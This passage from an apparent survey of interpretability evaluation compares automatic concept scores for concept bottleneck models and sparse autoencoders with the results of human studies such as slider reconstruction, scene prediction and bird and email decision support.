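Yu and colleagues gave people much the same rules as the VLM, including the list of properties and the minimum of five images. Their result therefore shows that the VLM and people count common properties in similar ways, but not that a unit with more common properties has more meanings. A unit that responds only to sharks may have three common properties, "shark", "blue" and "water", but most people would say it has one meaning.

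Converting the correlations to agreement on pairs makes the two results easier to compare. If ratings and scores are normally distributed, the correlations correspond to about 56% agreement for CPE and 68% for VPS, where guessing would give 50%. Both are below the 75% that Yu and colleagues reported for CPE, although their pairs may have been easier because they chose units with different degrees of polysemanticity.

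The evidence for VPS is also not fully independent. *CBM-Bench* uses the earlier user studies as part of its argument both against CPE, which conflicts with them, and for VPS, which agrees with them. Members of the benchmark's team co-wrote the papers that introduced three of the five models, including CFM.

The benchmark's new study is better evidence, but its statistics are inconsistent. CPE has the weaker correlation, so with the same number of concepts it should have the larger p-value, but the reported p-values are 0.002 for CPE and 0.023 for VPS. If both correlations used all 60 concepts, the p-value for CPE would be about 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The study favours VPS, but *CBM-Bench* acknowledges that it did not establish a significant difference between the two correlations.

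### Relying on another model's idea of similarity

Coherence, CPE and VPS can be computed for a unit that responds to wet feathers even if no dataset labels them, but the scores can reflect the unit's meaning only if the second model represents wetness. If DINOv2 gave wet and dry feathers nearly the same vectors, a unit for wet feathers and a unit for all feathers would look equally coherent. If it gave very different vectors to birds seen from the front and from the side, a good unit could appear to have two meanings. These scores therefore assume that the second model groups images as people would, instead of assuming that the labels are correct.

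This assumption can fail even for simple concepts. CLIP labels Shapes3D poorly, for example, so using it to evaluate units trained on those images is doubtful. Errors can also be shared. If an SAE learns from CLIP's activations and an evaluator uses CLIP to compare images, both can group images in the same mistaken way, and the unit will look coherent.

Evaluators can check for this by changing the second model. When *CBM-Bench* replaced DINOv2 with OpenCLIP or an earlier version of DINO, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest VPS at low thresholds, though some rankings changed at higher thresholds. The entropy score of Tapli and colleagues was much less stable across VLMs. Agreement between several models makes a result more credible, but models trained on similar images may share mistakes.

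## Human judgement compared with automatic scores

Researchers who use label-free scores assume that a second model groups images as people would. Those who use F1 or the DCI scores assume that a unit matching the labels will mean the same thing to whoever reads it. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving people a task that depends on understanding the concepts, then checking whether people do better with the models that score higher.

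### What people are asked to do

| Task | What the person does | Scores it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | Looks at examples that activate a unit and writes a name | F1, semantic coherence |
| Find the intruder | Picks out the one example that does not belong | Semantic coherence, VPS |
| Control the units | Adjusts units until the output matches a target | Disentanglement, completeness |
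| Predict the output | Guesses the model's answer from its concepts | Task sufficiency |
| Correct the concepts | Changes concept scores that look wrong | Concept F1, leakage scores |
| Decide with help | Does the task with the model's support | Any score that differs between the models |

A study can check a score in this way only if its models differ in that score.

Different tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people each answered 18 questions. They named the concept behind a set of images, found the intruder among five images, or chose another image to go with four given ones. In one example, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A person could find it for either reason, so a correct answer doesn't show which concept they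 had in mind, but asking them to name the concept would.

Concept names also need checking, since several may fit the same concept. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), nine people wrote 303 names for concepts after seeing only words associated with each one. People then rated names without knowing their source, and scored those from a language model at least as highly as those from other people and far above names borrowed from similar concepts. This supports using a language model to name concepts, but it doesn't show how the model under study uses those concepts.

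### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared disentanglement scores with human performance in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They gave people one slider for each unit of an image-generating model and asked them to match a target image. Moving a slider changed the image immediately. People who understand what each slider does should reach the target quickly.

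One dataset was dSprites, with its small white shapes. The other consisted of curves that add a straight line to a sine wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃·sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's size, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people on Mechanical Turk used three models with five units each. One model's sliders controlled the true factors, and the other two models were a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's extra constraints. People succeeded when the image agreed with the target by at least 90%, and they could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

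| Data | Model | Disentanglement | MIG | Targets reached | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, disentanglement, MIG and the share of targets reached rank the models in the same order. This agreement supports the scores, but only for large differences between models. We can't tell from it which property helped people, because disentanglement and MIG rise together.

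The two VAEs have the same disentanglement score, but people found the one for curves much easier. The true-factor models were about equally difficult on both datasets, so the data alone probably don't explain the gap. In the VAE for curves, one slider controlled the slope and another the height. In the VAE for dSprites, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found confusing. A single average score doesn't distinguish a mixture of factors that people can work with from one that they can't.

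Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional task, in which people saw an image and guessed whether one hidden unit was low, medium or high, using example images for each level. With the curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Some questions about the true factors were almost impossible, because a wave looks nearly the same at the lowest and highest phase. The autoencoder's examples were so alike that people could match them by eye, and participants who thought aloud said they did this without working out what the unit meant. An evaluator relying on this task would have missed these reasons and concluded that disentanglement makes models harder to understand.

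The slider task needs no concept labels, so Ross and colleagues could also use it on handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. People reached 73% of targets with a model that had a separate control for the digit and 38% with an autoencoder. The gap may be larger than this, because the researchers excluded anyone who reached no target. With ten-unit models, they kept 88% of the people who used the model with a digit control and 42% of those who used the autoencoder.

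This method requires a model that can turn its units back into an image. A standard CBM can't do that, so the results support disentanglement scores for image generators more directly than for CBMs.

### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could predict a model's output from its concepts. The model named the type of scene in a photograph. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. For example, a bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa might subtract 1.3.

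The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, they marked every concept as present or absent, and the interface used their answers to compute scores for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Labelled concepts found | Model's output predicted |
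|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not asked | 60% |

For the concept groups, the last column counts how often the scene with the highest score was the model's output. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the ground-truth concepts gave the right scene, so someone who marked exactly the labelled concepts would have scored 100%. But people's own judgements about the concepts led to the wrong scene in more than a third of cases.

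The advantage of 5 percentage points over example images is too small to be reliable. Individual results had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the groups were equal in size and these deviations describe differences between people, the standard error of the advantage is about 7 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of people's preferences. When people could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The prediction task didn't go beyond 32 concepts, and predictions were about equally accurate with 8, 16 and 32. The evidence shows that people take more time and miss more with longer lists, but it doesn't establish a number of concepts above which they stop understanding. The length of the list is still a concern for CBMs with the usual 112 CUB concepts, since F1 and the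 DCI scores don't measure the effort of reading so many.

### Precision and trust

One way to shorten an explanation is to show only a few active concepts for each image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, proposed a score for models that do this. Clarity is the harmonic mean of three quantities: the share of concepts that are inactive (S), the share of active concepts that are correct (P) and the accuracy on the task (A):

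Clarity = 3·S·P·A / (P·A + S·A + S·P)

P is the precision part of F1. The score leaves out recall because a short explanation may omit some true concepts. On CUB, a model that used a VLM named 77% of species correctly, but only 15% of its active concepts were right, which gave it a Clarity of 0.32. A model trained on human labels named 70% of species correctly, and 53% of its active concepts were right, which gave it a Clarity of 0.69.

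Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people 30 images each, along with the concepts that a model had marked as active. People judged from the concepts whether the model had classified each image correctly, on a scale from −2 to 2. A model's trust score is the average of these ratings. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision.

This is some of the best evidence that a score based on labels matches what people think of an explanation, but it doesn't show that Clarity is better than precision. The reported regression statistics imply that the correlations come from only about eight models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value from about 0.70 to 0.99.

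People also tended to trust models with higher task accuracy less. They were judging whether the concepts fitted the image, which was a poor guide to whether the model's answer was right.

### Sorting emails and sparrows with a CBM

An explanation can look convincing without helping anyone make a better decision. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested decisions directly in two studies with 705 participants in total.

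In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each study used a CBM with six concepts, a number chosen partly because of the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues. The email concepts included "time pressure", "operational tone" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

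Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The CBM was right about eight of them and wrong about two. Participants had one of four levels of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

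With emails, all three kinds of support helped, but they did not differ significantly. With sparrows, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without support, while people who saw only the answer did not. But the difference between seeing the answer alone and seeing it with the concepts was not significant, so this doesn't prove that the concepts themselves helped. Anyone who accepted every answer from the model would have been right 80% of the time, and even the best groups were only 3 percentage points better than that.

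Concepts should be most useful when the model is wrong, because they can reveal the mistake. The email results showed some sign of this. When the model's answer was wrong, people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind with sparrows.

### Which concepts people corrected

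People in the last group could click on a concept to switch it on or off, and the model then updated its answer.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

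People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, as the designers of CBMs intend. But they left most wrong concepts unchanged, partly because about a third of the people never changed anything. Assuming everyone saw a similar number of errors, the people who made changes corrected about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong sparrow concepts. Simulated interventions, by contrast, correct every concept they check.

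When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. The people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails. But the odds ratio for a correct answer on emails, compared with people without support, also rose from 1.65 to 2.04, so motivation could plausibly explain part of the improvement.

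### Why clear concepts may have helped more

Changing concepts went with better answers for sparrows but not for emails. Bogani and colleagues think one reason is that the sparrow concepts are easier to check. A person can see in a photograph whether the chest is striped, but whether an email has an "operational tone" depends more on the reader. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the values for sparrows but only 74% for emails. If careful readers disagree about a quarter of the values, many of a user's "corrections" to the model will just replace one debatable value with another.

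Familiarity also differed between the two studies. Most people have practice spotting suspicious emails, and participants gave the highest confidence rating in 25% of their answers about emails, compared with 12% for sparrows. People who are already sure have less reason to examine a model's concepts. Since clarity and familiarity changed together, the studies can't separate their effects.

The email CBM also predicted some concepts much better than others. On 1,000 test emails, F1 was 0.91 for "time pressure" but only 0.38 for "reply request" and 0.14 for "attachment interaction". The model missed 93% of the emails labelled with the attachment concept, although a reader can fairly easily check whether an email has it. The CBM still classified about 92% of these emails correctly, so a user would have seen mostly correct classifications alongside some very poorly predicted concepts.

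### Trust, and what the studies did not vary

Seeing or changing concepts had no significant effect on overall trust in the model. However, on one of the eight trust questions, people who changed at least one concept agreed less that "the system can perform the task better than a novice human user" than people who saw only the model's answer. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5, compared with 4, for emails and 4, compared with 5, for sparrows. The difference appeared on the same question in both studies, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Their lower trust could be reasonable, since they had looked for mistakes and found some.

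Each study used a single CBM, and Bogani and colleagues did not systematically vary the accuracy of its concepts. The results therefore can't show whether a model with a higher F1 or better disentanglement would have helped people more.

The closest evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, which covered items that the CBM classified correctly but with up to two wrong concepts. Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 for people who could not change the concepts and by 1.21 for people who could. These factors differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. This is at most a hint that wrong concepts lead people to reject correct classifications.

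Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, compared accurate and inaccurate models in a blackjack task. People without special expertise changed concepts more often when the model was inaccurate. Bogani and colleagues see some evidence in this study that changing concepts helps most when a model is less accurate. But each condition had only 13 people, who had to use continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth 10.

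### Whether labels already count as human evaluation

Some researchers measure agreement with labelled data instead of running a study with people. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, compare their units with an annotated dataset as a "best-effort approach" to evaluating interpretability, but warn that limits in the annotations may count against methods that learn without labels. Klotz and colleagues call their evaluation of SAEs "human-grounded", although it involves no user study. They also test matched units on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Units from larger SAEs often responded less well to these changes, which the researchers take as a loss of interpretability.

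Relying on labels is reasonable because a labelled dataset can contain far more human judgements than a user study could collect, and every new model can be given the same test. If thousands of people have marked where they see a wing, a unit whose activations match their marks probably detects something that most people would call a wing.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, object that a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and meaningless to a patient. An existing dataset's labels may not include the concepts that a given reader uses, or a familiar name may have a different meaning in the dataset.

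They describe understanding as transferring names from a person's concepts to a model's units. In their account, the person has a knob for each concept they know, such as an object's size, and watches the units while turning the knobs to change the object. The person can safely name a unit "size" if only the size knob affects it and turning that knob up always moves the unit's average value in the same direction.

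Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, under a definition based on interventions instead of the importance matrix, so disentanglement alone is not enough. Suppose six sizes, from smallest to largest, give a unit the values 3, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The unit depends only on size, and a decision tree can recover the size exactly, so disentanglement, completeness and informativeness can all be 1. But a person who sees the value rise from 3 to 4 can't tell that the object has gone from the smallest size to the largest. Explicitness could reveal this problem, because simple probes would do badly. The problem does not arise for a hard score that accurately tracks a yes-or-no concept, because there are only two values to order.

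This standard does not require completeness. Several units may track size, as long as the person can trace each one back to size.

The two views differ more over whose labels count than over whether labels are needed. Checking the two conditions still requires knowing the reader's own concepts. Other people's labels are a reasonable substitute for the reader's own when the concepts are sparrow markings, on which two annotators mostly agreed. They are a weaker substitute when the concept is the tone of an email, and the concept labels in the email dataset came from language models prompted with expert examples.

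The name a unit gets can also depend on the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used two labelled datasets to name 123 units of the same network, 60 units got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. This could happen even if the annotators agreed, because the datasets contain different images and concepts. Agreement with labels therefore can't establish what a unit means to people in general.

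Labels also record only whether someone saw a concept, not whether a reader could use it to predict the model's output. In the scene study, even explanations that were perfect according to the labels often didn't let readers predict the output.

### Limits of asking people

Studies with people cost money each time, while a program can recompute F1 after every training run. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on 125 participants, and Bogani and colleagues recruited 952 people at £1.30 each, or about £1,240 before bonuses. These sums are modest for one experiment, but testing 20 versions of a model this way would cost 20 times as much.

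Participants' inattention is another problem. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed, 130 were in the group without support. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the CBM's benefit look smaller than it is.

People can also approve of an explanation that is false. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers whether an explanation was visible in the image, described it faithfully and had a clear causal link to the prediction. Volunteers could check the first two by looking at the image, but they could not observe what caused the prediction, so their answers to the third show only whether the link seemed plausible. The study also used only images that the models had classified correctly, so volunteers never saw an explanation of a wrong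 answer.

In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that people often find explanations written by language models more plausible than other kinds, but that these explanations may not reflect how the model works. A stricter test is to have a second language model predict a unit's activity from its description. In one early study they cite, only about 1,000 of 307,200 units scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns.

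Language models can also replace human judges during training. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model summarise each concept from examples and another use the summary to highlight matching words in new texts. They then trained their classifier to make its concepts agree with the highlights. Language models give feedback far faster than people could, but the classifier may learn concepts that suit the language model better than they suit readers. A high rating from the same language model is therefore weak evidence that people understand the concepts, so Sun and colleagues also ran tests with people.
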